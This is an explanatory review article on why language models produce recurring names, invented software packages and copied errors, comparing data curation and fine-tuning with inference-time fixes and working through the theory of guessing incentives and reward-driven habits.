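# Recurring and Irrelevant Hallucinations in Language Models: Data Curation and Fine-Tuning Compared with Inference-Time Fixes

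## What recurring and irrelevant content is, and where it can be corrected

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Their answers are usually fluent, but certain words, names and false claims recur across answers, even when nothing in the request calls for them. People often call all of this "hallucination", but the word covers several faults, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

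In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four current models, using prompts as simple as "Write a story". A character named Elias appeared in 26.5% of them. In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, the software developer Willison describes an example from programming. Bar Lanyado put 2,500 coding questions to several models and noticed that they repeatedly recommended a nonexistent package, "huggingface-cli". In January 2024 Lanyado published a harmless package under that name, and it received 30,000 downloads in three months.

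### False statements, habits and loops

The Elias stories contain nothing false, because telling a story about a character is not a claim that the character exists. Each story is unobjectionable alone, and the fault shows only when someone reads many of them. By contrast, a single answer that advises installing the package is already wrong, because it implies that the package exists, and the official registry of Python packages shows that it does not.

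A false statement is a claim that is wrong or made up. A habit is a word, name, phrase or theme that a model produces across many separate answers far more often than the requests warrant. It may be true or harmless. A loop is the same text repeated within a single answer, as when a chatbot prints one sentence over and over until it reaches its length limit.

Of these, only the false statement is a hallucination in the strict sense. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) propose breaking the output into separate claims and calling it a hallucination if at least one claim is false in a reference world, meaning whatever counts as true for the task. The reference world is the source article for a summary, the public record for a question about Nobel prizes, and the registry for a software package. By this test, habits and loops are not hallucinations as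 long as every claim in them is true.

Liu and colleagues trace the word "hallucination" to research on machine translation, where it first meant a translation irrelevant to the source sentence. Researchers working on summaries then applied it to any passage that the source did not support, even a true one. The narrower sense of factual error came later.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) instead defines a hallucination as output that conflicts with the model's training data or with the input, whatever the facts may be. If a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics, its answer is out of date but is not a hallucination under this definition. The choice of definition matters to anyone trying to fix hallucinations by cleaning data, because a falsehood that a model learned faithfully from its training text counts as a hallucination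 only under the first definition. The wider usage, in which a hallucination is any fluent output that is false, invented or unsupported by the input, is more practical for comparing remedies because it applies wherever the error came from.

Habits are harder to define, because frequency alone does not make an expression a habit. A legal answer may need the word "liability" twenty times. In *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) define a verbal tic as a recurrent expression "only weakly tied to local communicative need", so whether an expression counts as a tic depends on its context. Their review (version of 1 October 2026) collected no model responses of its own and found few comparable measurements for the newest models, so it is a source for the definition but not for rates.

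An output can also be both hallucinated and recurring, such as the name of a nonexistent package that a model repeatedly recommends.

### From scores to words

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, based on the text so far. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

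Suppose a story has reached "The keeper's name was" and only three tokens can come next, with invented logits of 4 for Elias, 2 for Thomas and 1 for Ruth. Softmax gives Elias 84%, Thomas 11% and Ruth 4%. A thousand separate requests that reached this point would yield about 840 keepers named Elias. Sampling works correctly in each request, and no draw affects the next request.

Several settings change how the next token is sampled. Temperature divides every logit before softmax, so the share of Elias rises to 98% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 63% at 2. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so at 0.8 every keeper in the example is named Elias. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the highest. The last three settings remove improbable tokens, so they do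 little against a habit, which consists of tokens the model scores as probable.

Many false statements also recur. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package name and reran each one ten times. Of the invented names, 43% came back in all ten runs and 39% in none. The names that never came back look like chance results of sampling, but a name that comes back every time must be at or near the top of the model's ranking. When Spracklen and colleagues tightened top-p, top-k and min-p to exclude unlikely tokens, the share of invented packages rose slightly. Raising the temperature would make Elias appear less often, but at the highest setting 31.8% of the packages that GPT-3.5 named did not exist.

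Loops are easier to catch while the model runs, because the repeated text is already in the answer. One sampling rule, DRY ("Don't Repeat Yourself"), blocks sequences that have already occurred word for word. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) point out in *Antislop* that DRY reliably stops loops but cannot detect a pattern that emerges only across many independent answers.

### Stages of training and points of correction

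The logits depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pre-training, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, gives the example of "to be or not to …". If the model confidently predicts "the", the loss is high, and the training algorithm shifts the weights to make "be" more probable. The loss is usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the token that came next. A probability of 90% on "be" gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 1% gives a loss of 4.6.

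Post-training is all the training after that, and it turns a text predictor into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training on chosen example answers. Preference training raises the probability of answers that people or other models judged better than the alternatives; direct preference optimization (DPO) does this directly from pairs of answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. According to *Lecture 1* of the RLHF Book, a textbook on post-training, SFT often teaches a model to repeat specific token sequences, whereas preference training modifies answers as a whole.

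Developers can correct a fault at four points along this path:

- **The data.** They filter, deduplicate or rewrite text before the model learns from it.
- **The training signal.** They change the loss, the reward or the judgements that decide which answers training reinforces. In April 2025, by CSET's account, a change in post-training made ChatGPT excessively agreeable, and its developer withdrew the model and revised the training objective.
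- **The weights of a finished model.** They train it further on a narrow target, or apply unlearning, which is further training meant to remove one piece of knowledge or behaviour.
- **The running system.** They leave the weights alone and change what surrounds them: the hidden instructions before a conversation (the system prompt), the documents that retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) looks up and places in the prompt, or the rules for drawing tokens, including constrained decoding, which removes forbidden tokens from the draw.

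A fault can be corrected somewhere other than where it arose. CSET attributes a fixation on goblins in GPT models in April 2026 to two post-training processes, and it also quotes a leaked system prompt with the words "Never talk about goblins". Faults can also arise outside the model's weights. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, refused to criticise China's ruling party when people used it through the company's own service, but not when they downloaded the weights and ran them alone. A layer around the model had caused the refusals, so correcting them would not have required retraining.

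Who can make a correction also depends on where it is made. Anyone can write an instruction. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) observe in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* that retraining needs the weights and many decoding rules need the logits, and that most users have neither.

### Measuring habits, errors and costs

For habits the basic measure is the over-representation ratio, which Paech and colleagues write as

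ρ(p) = f_LLM(p) / f_human(p),

the frequency of a pattern p in model text divided by its frequency in human text. In the stories that Hamilton and Mimno collected, "Elias" occurs 2,428 times per million words. In a collection of 2,700 contemporary English novels it occurs 2.7 times per million. The ratio is 2,428 / 2.7, or about 900.

These ratios need care when a word is rare in human writing, because the denominator is then tiny. "Elara", another stock name, occurs 1,221 times per million words in the same stories, 1.2 times in web fiction and 0.0 times, to one decimal place, in the novels. Its ratio is therefore about 1,000 against web fiction and has no usable value against the novels. Paech and colleagues arrived at 85,513 using a different model and human baseline. A high ratio also doesn't mean that readers will notice the word. "Clockmaker" has a ratio of roughly 1,000 against the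 novels but appears in fewer than 7% of the stories, while "keeper" has a ratio of about 200 and appears in nearly half.

Using the ratio also requires knowing which words to count. Mozo Quesada and colleagues avoid this by measuring the chance that two characters, picked at random from a set of stories, share a name. If three characters out of ten are called Elara and the rest all have different names, the chance is (3 × 2) / (10 × 9), or 6.7%. When they banned the known names, the repetition moved to new ones, which their measure detected but a count of listed words would have missed.

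The hallucination rate measures false statements as the number of wrong items divided by all items of that kind. For software, it is the share of packages a model names that do not exist in the official registry. If ten answers name fifty packages and two do not exist, the rate is 4%. The share of answers that name a nonexistent package would be 10% if both are in the same answer and 20% if they are in different answers.

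A model's rank can depend heavily on whether its hallucination rate is counted per package or per answer. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, ran five models on about 40,000 programming requests each. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate of the five per package named, 5.02%, and the lowest per answer, 2.15%, mainly because it declined or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the requests. The rates also depend on how "does not exist" is defined. When Churilov later checked the names against the live registries and stopped counting correct code in which a module's name merely differs from its package's name, every model's rate fell by about a fifth.

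A model can score well while refusing a third of its work, so remedies should also be judged by what they take away. The most serious loss, and the easiest to overlook, is ability. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher retrained five models to sound warmer. Error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, while scores on standard benchmarks held steady. Retraining can also reduce variety. When Paech and colleagues used DPO against overused phrases, the model's vocabulary narrowed and its writing score fell by 6 to 15 points out of 100, though their gentler training method avoided nearly all of that loss. Inference-time remedies tend to slow the model instead. The same team's sampler, which backs up and redraws whenever a banned phrase appears, cut generation speed by 69% to 96%.

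Both retraining and lists of banned phrases need upkeep. Developers must repeat the retraining for each new model version, and the lists become outdated because each model family overuses different phrases. The model running under a given name can also change. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro on 22 September 2026 and, according to Wu and colleagues, began serving a less repetitive version under the same name three days later.

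### How marked the habits are

A language model's habits are distinctive enough to identify it. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to five chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3). They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each and tested it on 1,000 more. The classifier named the right chatbot 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

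They then altered the texts to find out which features distinguish one model from another. A classifier still reached 88.9% accuracy after they removed punctuation and formatting and shuffled the words. This means that much of the difference is in which words a model uses and how often. Accuracy was 91.4% on answers that another model had paraphrased, 91.8% on translations into Chinese, and only 58.1% on summaries.

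In further experiments, Sun and colleagues found that the signature depends heavily on fine-tuning data and little on sampling. When they generated answers from one model with different sampling methods, a classifier could tell the methods apart only 50% to 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. When they fine-tuned Llama and Gemma, two pre-trained models from different companies, on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues, accuracy in telling the models apart dropped from 96.5% to 59.8%. In the reverse experiment, they fine-tuned one copy of a pre-trained model on Llama's answers and another copy on Gemma's, and a classifier told the two copies apart with 98.9% accuracy.

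These chatbots date from 2024, and a distinguishing mark is not necessarily a fault. Opening an answer with "certainly", for example, harms nobody. The test also compares models with each other and not with human writers, so the classifier cannot use a habit that all of them share to the same degree, and the test would understate a case like Elias.

### The claim under test

Many people who build or study language models suspect that data curation and fine-tuning are the best ways to correct recurring and irrelevant content, and that instructions, retrieval and decoding rules only hide it. This view combines three separate questions.

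The fine-tuning experiments suggest that habits often come from training, but bad data may not be the cause. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that the objectives of training would produce errors even if the training text contained none.

Changing a model's training may not remove recurring and irrelevant content. A pattern may persist after developers delete its most obvious source, or a new one may replace it. A model that no longer makes one false statement may also have started making others.

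Finding out whether changing the training works better than an inference-time fix, which leaves the weights unchanged, takes experiments that try both on the same fault. A good result for retraining alone doesn't show that it is the better remedy. The comparison also has to account for any ability or variety the model loses under each remedy, and for the delay and upkeep each adds.

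## How false associations are learned from text

Pre-training rewards a model for matching the frequencies of its training text, whether or not that text is true. For example, in almost any corpus a date follows "was born on", so a model completing "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on" lowers its loss by putting nearly all its probability on dates. If the corpus never gives Kalai's birthday, the model has no basis for favoring one date, and it minimizes its loss by spreading the probability over all of them. The software still has to pick one, so the reader sees a specific date with no sign that 364 others were about as likely.

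For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and three co-authors asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times in May 2025, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, as Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

### Facts that appear only once

The same four researchers proved that pre-training causes such errors even when the training text contains no falsehoods. Their proof compares writing a text with judging whether a finished text is valid, which should be easier. In the later version of the argument, published in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) divide all plausible texts into a set of valid ones, V, and a set of errors, E. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability it assigns to E.

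In the judging task, half the items are valid texts from the same source as the training data and half are random picks from E. Any language model can take this test as it stands. Its verdict on a text counts as "valid" whenever it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If err_iiv is the share of verdicts it gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), then

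err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and the total probability of those texts in the training source.

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways a verdict can be wrong. The first is to give an error a probability above the threshold. That error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model would generate it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, over twice as much. The second is to give valid texts probabilities below the threshold. A calibrated model gives the texts below the threshold the same total probability as the training source does. Each valid text among them has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they account for at most |V|/|E|, and the rest must fall on errors.

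When a model answers questions, that ratio is the number of valid answers to a single question divided by the number of wrong ones. A question about someone's birthday has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so the ratio is 2/364, or about 0.5%. Subtracting so little leaves roughly twice the rate of wrong verdicts. A model can learn to judge spelling from examples, but no pattern connects a person to a birthday, so its verdicts on birthdays missing from the corpus will be poor.

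Alan Turing showed that the share of a sample made up of items that occur exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. This gives an estimate of how many facts are missing from the training data. Kalai and colleagues use it to derive their best-known result, that a pre-trained model's hallucination rate on arbitrary facts should be at least about the share of training facts that appear only once. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear only once, the model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays.

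Suppose the corpus holds 100 million birthday statements, and 20 million of them are each the only mention of a person's birthday. By Turing's estimate, about 20% of further questions from the same source would concern people whose birthdays the corpus never gives. A model that answers those questions as often as the training text does can only guess, and gets 364 of every 365 wrong. Its overall error rate is 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%. The theorem's guaranteed minimum is lower because it subtracts 2/364 and a sampling term from the 20%. The sampling term is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training statements. For 100 million statements, the sampling term is 1.5% and the guaranteed minimum error rate is 18.0%. For one million, they are 11.8% and 7.7%.

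Country capitals appear so often that almost none are singletons. The bound is therefore close to zero, and models do rarely get capitals wrong. References to books and articles fit the theory less well. Most published work turns up in several places online, so the singleton share should be low, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database does. They give a similar explanation for miscounted letters. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", a word that reaches the model as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, got it right. Cleaner text would not obviously fix either fault.

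### What the bound assumes

The proof relies mainly on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. The theorem needs a weak form of calibration, in which δ is near zero. Pre-training tends to produce this because δ equals the slope of the loss as all the above-threshold probabilities are scaled up or down together. If δ were not near zero, this scaling would still lower the loss, and training would adjust the probabilities accordingly. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this account, since the pre-trained model was well calibrated and reinforcement learning made it less so.

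*Why Language Models Hallucinate* therefore rejects the common view that hallucination is inevitable, and limits its claim to pre-trained models that fit their text well. A program that answers "I don't know" to everything never errs, and neither does one that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions and declines the rest. The theorem allows this because both programs are badly calibrated.

Kalai and Vempala's 2024 proof did not include abstention. The later proof allows "I don't know" in the training text and treats it as a valid answer, but the bound still holds. In the theorem's model of the data, a question is answered with "I don't know" at a fixed rate that does not depend on what the language model has learned. A model that copies this rate will abstain on some questions it could have answered and guess on others it could not. Adding abstentions to the corpus therefore does not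 by itself prevent hallucination. This argument does not cover teaching a particular model where its own knowledge ends, as some fine-tuning does.

A follow-up paper, *Innovation* (2026), points out that the 2024 framework counts whatever the source of documents can produce as a "fact", with no separate test of truth. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes a statement that Wikipedia does not contain, even a true one. The 2025 proof avoids this by separating valid texts from errors, but to do so it must assume that the corpus contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues expect higher hallucination rates from real corpora, which do contain errors.

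Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They began with bigram models, which predict each word from only the previous one, and trained each model on 10,000 film records listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the share of once-only records rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. It stayed below the once-only share because miscalibration also rose, and the bound subtracts it.

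They then fine-tuned four small, older models (two versions each of T5 and GPT-2) on synthetic biographies. To try to break the models' calibration, they repeated 5% of the training examples ten times, which makes a model overconfident about those examples and less likely to generate facts it has barely learned. In T5-Small, with 27.65% of the biographies seen once, repetition late in training cut hallucination by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions held steady, though it would have kept improving slowly without the repetition. In GPT-2, whose left-to-right design most of today's chatbots share, late repetition increased hallucination, and early repetition reduced it by only 8% to 10%.

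Deleting falsehoods during curation therefore cannot remove the rare-fact bound, which already assumes that the training text contains none, but changing how often true statements appear might. Deduplication, which strips repeated text from a corpus, could do harm by leaving a fact with a single mention. But Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may start bringing up the repeated facts unprompted. They compare this to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Anthropic's chatbot that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers amplified one feature inside it.

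### Tests that reward guessing

Developers could use post-training to teach a model to stop guessing, and many techniques do reduce hallucination, but it persists. Kalai and colleagues offer an explanation. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. A blind guess at a birthday therefore earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Guessing never scores worse, whatever the model knows. Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. In the tenth, WildBench, graders score answers out of ten, and under its instructions "I don't know" would probably get a 3 or 4, less than a fair answer with factual errors.

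SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, shows how much a single accuracy score can hide.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |

o4-mini scores higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it makes nearly four times as many errors. If each error subtracted one point, GPT-5-mini would score about −5 out of 100 and o4-mini about −56. The accuracy ranking also depended on how often GPT-5-mini declined to answer. When the question included an instruction to guess and a note that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini scored higher, with 21.8% accuracy to o4-mini's 20.2%.

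The proposed reform is to print the scoring rule in the question. If a wrong answer loses L points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3, that means answering only above 75% confidence. To see whether this would change which remedies developers adopt, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple fix that leaves the weights unchanged. The model answers twice, compares its two answers, and abstains if they disagree. According to the published scores, in runs from February 2026 this cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro and from about 44% to 14% for GPT-5. It also lowered their accuracy, from 71% to 61% and from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question included the scoring rule, and the fix was adapted to choose the better answer if abstaining was not allowed, it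 improved the scores of all four models in the trial at every penalty.

This is good evidence that the incentive exists. The experiment doesn't test whether the incentive has led laboratories to turn down such remedies, which is harder to know from outside. Kalai and colleagues concede that people seldom state a confidence threshold when they ask a chatbot something, so stating one in the test makes it less like ordinary use. Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive either, because a model that searches and finds nothing still gains by guessing.

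*Why Language Models Hallucinate* also distinguishes false statements from habits such as opening too many answers with "Certainly". One dedicated test can be enough to correct that habit, because dropping the word barely lowers scores on other tests. A model that stops guessing, however, loses points on nearly all of them.

### Popular associations that displace correct ones

Guessing among equally likely dates produces scattered errors, like the three different birthdays from DeepSeek-V3, but it is a poor explanation for recurring errors. Many of the invented package names that Spracklen and colleagues recorded came back in every rerun, which would almost never happen if all the wrong names were equally likely. Something must make one particular wrong answer more likely than the others.

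One possible cause is competition between facts that share most of their wording. In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) use the term "knowledge overshadowing" for cases where one condition in a question outweighs another. For example, a model asked for a famous singer in North Korea answers "Kim Jong Un". Text about North Korea mentions its leader so often that "North Korea" determines the answer and "singer" has little effect. A model can therefore combine two true sentences into a false one even when its training data contains no errors.

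Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, turned this into a measurement. They built pairs of facts that share some words and differ in others, with the popular fact appearing *m* times in the training data and the rarer one *n* times. The hallucination rate, HR, is how often the model gives the popular answer to the rarer question. They divide it by RR, how often the model gives that answer where it is correct, so that a model which never learned the popular fact does not look immune. The result, R = HR/RR, depends on the ratio P = *m*/*n* as

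R(P) = α log(P/P_c),

where α and P_c are constants fitted to the data. The same form holds for L, the length of the whole question relative to its distinctive words, and for S, the size of the model. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", one distinctive word stands among seven, so L is 7.

To obtain these curves, they trained models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on synthetic sequences of random tokens, varying P from 2:1 to 100:1 and L from 1:1 to 100:1. Overshadowing increased with P, L and model size. Random tokens let them control the counts exactly, which is impossible in natural language because nobody can list every way of phrasing a fact. But using random tokens also makes it uncertain how far the effect of model size carries over to much larger models that learn from ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on made-up facts about places,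 times and the order of events, written in ordinary language, to check whether the law held there too.

Because R grows with the logarithm of the imbalance, going from 100:1 to 10:1 lowers R by the same amount as going from 10:1 to 1:1. A curator who removes nine-tenths of the surplus may therefore get only half the reduction in R that full balance would bring. The curator also has to know which facts compete. And the imbalance often accurately reflects the world, where people write far more about North Korea's leader than about its singers.

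Checking any of this against a real training corpus was nearly impossible until open corpora became available. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) tested whether models could judge if one sentence follows from another, and found that they relied on remembered statements and on how common the words were. It estimated word frequency from Google's public table of phrase frequencies because the training corpora were secret or too large to search. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes an index of RedPajama's 1.3 trillion tokens, built to test whether the number of times a phrase occurs in this open training corpus helps predict hallucination. Zhang and colleagues examined OLMo, an open model, alongside its public training corpus, Dolma, and found that more frequent knowledge tended to displace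 less frequent knowledge, as it had in their synthetic data.

Commercial models show the same pattern in their answers. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question described a life that could fit either person, then added one fact that ruled one of them out. A simplified example is whether Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein was the physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity". The words "special relativity" make a model more likely to answer Einstein, despite the "not". Across eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, without web search, error rates ranged from 2.50% to 37.23%. Models made many of these errors even though they answered correctly when asked about the deciding fact alone.

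They also wrote 500 everyday questions with a tempting wrong answer. A question of this type asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models answer that it is better to walk, presumably because short distances and walking appear together in so much text, even though the car has to be there to be washed. On the 500 questions, the error rate was 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek.

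Hu and colleagues support their account with a theorem. It puts the odds of the tempting answer over the right one at no less than about

π(k_s, t_s) / π(k*, t*),

multiplied by how firmly each association implies its answer. Here π is the frequency in pre-training of a cue *k* together with the response *t* that usually goes with it, the subscript *s* marks the tempting shortcut, and the star marks the correct path. The theorem is less of an explanation than it looks. It assumes that once the two candidates are on the table, the rest of the prompt does nothing to shift the balance between them, which is close to assuming the failure it sets out to explain. Nor can anyone outside the companies count the real frequencies for these models. The finding about isolated facts stands without the theorem, and it is the more useful part.

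An inference-time fix can help when the model has learned the right fact but fails to use it, but it can't recover a fact that was never in the training data. CoDA, a decoding method from Zhang and colleagues, hides parts of the question in turn, finds the words whose removal barely changes the prediction, and amplifies their influence. It improved factuality by 13.1%, 18.3% and 27.9% on three benchmarks without retraining. This suggests that training is not the only way to address the cause of this kind of error.

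Another remedy changes the training data without changing the frequencies. According to *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024), models tend to learn which words appear together instead of the fact that connects them, which is enough to answer simple questions but not to reason with the fact. Training on text that only implied the association, so that word co-occurrence could not capture it, taught models facts they could apply more widely. The experiments tested how pre-trained models learn new facts, not whether rewriting a whole corpus this way would work.

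### Errors copied from the corpus

Sometimes the text itself is wrong. The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" names a laboratory technique that doesn't exist. A pseudonymous Russian chemist spotted it in a paper on wastewater and flagged it in November 2022 on PubPeer, a site for comments on published research. According to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, the software engineer Alexander Magazinov then searched for other cases and found a two-column article from 1959 in which "vegetative" appears in the left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right. He suggested that software had read straight across the page and joined them.

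Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced "vegetative electron microscopy" to scans of two 1950s papers in *Bacteriological Reviews*. They also found a second source in Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, so a translator could easily turn the real technique, scanning electron microscopy, into the false one. The Iranian papers came out before GPT-3, which suggests that people put the phrase into the literature before chatbots could have spread it. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase.

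To find out when language models picked up the phrase, Snoswell and colleagues gave them snippets of the original papers and examined the continuations. The earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not produce the phrase, but GPT-3 consistently did. In a test of GPT-3.5, the 17 most probable continuations all contained it, and they were 2.2 times as probable as the next alternative. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still reproduced the error. The team compared public information about each model's training data and concluded that the phrase most likely entered through CommonCrawl, a vast collection of scraped web pages.

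That conclusion is inferred from which models had the error, because OpenAI does not release its training data and nobody could search it for the phrase. GPT-3 is also far larger than GPT-2 and may have memorised things that a smaller model would miss. The test does show that the association is in the weights, but it doesn't measure how often the phrase would appear in answers when the prompt did not include half of a 1950s sentence about bacteria.

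Copied errors are the most promising target for curation, because removing the text that contains them keeps the model from learning them. Post-training may also reduce them, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* says it does for common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. But it may help less with obscure technical phrases, which can go years without being contradicted in print, while famous misconceptions have been rebutted at length. Even after sleuths objected to "vegetative electron microscopy" in a paper about cellulose made by bacteria, the publisher Elsevier told Retraction Watch that the phrase was an acceptable short form of "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". Elsevier later issued a correction.

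People can only write a filter for a phrase they know about, and this one went unreported for years. Snoswell and colleagues point out that a simple keyword filter would also remove their own article and every other page that explains the mistake, and those are the pages a model could use to learn that the term is nonsense.

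## How rewards and preferences turn rare words into habits

Models repeat "vegetative electron microscopy" because the phrase was in their training text, but that doesn't explain why they overuse the name Elias. Novelists rarely use the name, so a model that only reproduced the frequencies of its training text would rarely use it either. Post-training, however, raises the probability of answers that score well, and a slightly higher score can multiply the frequency of whatever the high-scoring answers have in common.

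### From a small lead in reward to a large share of answers

In reinforcement learning, a grader gives each answer a reward. If training maximized only the average reward, the best strategy would be to always give the top-scoring answer, even if it scored only slightly higher than the others. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the loss of variety to this objective and proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome that earned it. A model trained this way produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards, so two kinds of story that scored 1.1 and 1.0 would appear 52% and 48% of the time.

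The usual safeguard is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Training then maximises

average of r(y) − β × KL(p_new ‖ p_old),

where p_old(y) and p_new(y) are the probabilities of an answer before and after training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p_new(y)/p_old(y)) over the new model's answers. It is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart. The number β sets how much the drift costs.

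*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution in a few lines. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot raise the total. This requires r(y) − β log(p_new(y)/p_old(y)) to have the same value for every answer, and solving for p_new gives

p_new(y) ∝ p_old(y) × exp(r(y)/β).

The symbol ∝ means the results still need scaling to add up to 1. DPO is designed to reach the same optimum without a separate grader.

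Suppose the starting model puts a lighthouse in 2% of its stories, and the grader scores those stories 3.9β higher than the rest. Since exp(3.9) is about 49, the odds of a lighthouse rise from 2:98 to about 99:98, or 50% of stories. A gap half as large would raise the share to 13%, and one twice as large would raise it to 98%.

Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so halving β has the same effect as doubling every lead in reward. A developer who loosens the penalty by lowering β, so that a model can improve at plotting, also amplifies the grader's slight preferences. These preferences can favour lighthouse stories indirectly. For example, a grader might give higher scores to calm stories with tidy endings, and lighthouse stories might happen to have both traits.

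Because the formula multiplies the old probability, a word that the starting model would never write stays at zero probability. But rarity alone does little to stop a word from becoming common. Hamilton and Mimno found "Elias" in only 50 of 272,600 amateur stories from a Reddit writing forum, or 0.02%. A model that started at that rate would need a lead of about 7.6β to reach the 26.5% they found in model output. That is only about twice the lead needed for the lighthouse in the invented example, although the name is about a hundred times rarer.

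The formula describes the end point of ideal training on one prompt. Real training stops earlier, and the model uses the same weights for every prompt, so rewarding an answer to one prompt can also change the answers to others.

Changing how the grader awards points can increase or reduce repetition. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) compared two reward schemes on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Under one, which trained the model directly on its own grading of its answers, a score for repeated word sequences rose from 11.51 to 13.58. Under the other, which compared answers in pairs and arranged the training as a curriculum, the score fell to 7.52. The first scheme also led the model to insert stray tokens. In one story, a string of underscores and symbols appears in place of the name of the newspaper a woman had reported for. Flaws like these persist through training when the grader doesn't penalize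 them.

### Raters who prefer familiar text

Some graders are people, and many automatic graders learn from people's ratings. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters have a "typicality bias", a preference for text that is familiar and easy to predict. They model the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log p_old(y) + noise,

where r_true is the real usefulness of the answer and p_old(y) is its probability under the model before post-training. A positive α means that the more predictable of two equally useful answers tends to get the higher rating.

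To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which raters scored correctness and overall helpfulness separately. They formed 6,874 pairs in which both answers responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness score, and found that the more predictable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness score. The estimated α was 0.57 when Llama 3.1 405B supplied the probabilities and 0.65 when GLM 4.5 did.

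Putting this reward into the tilting formula gives

p_new(y) ∝ p_old(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

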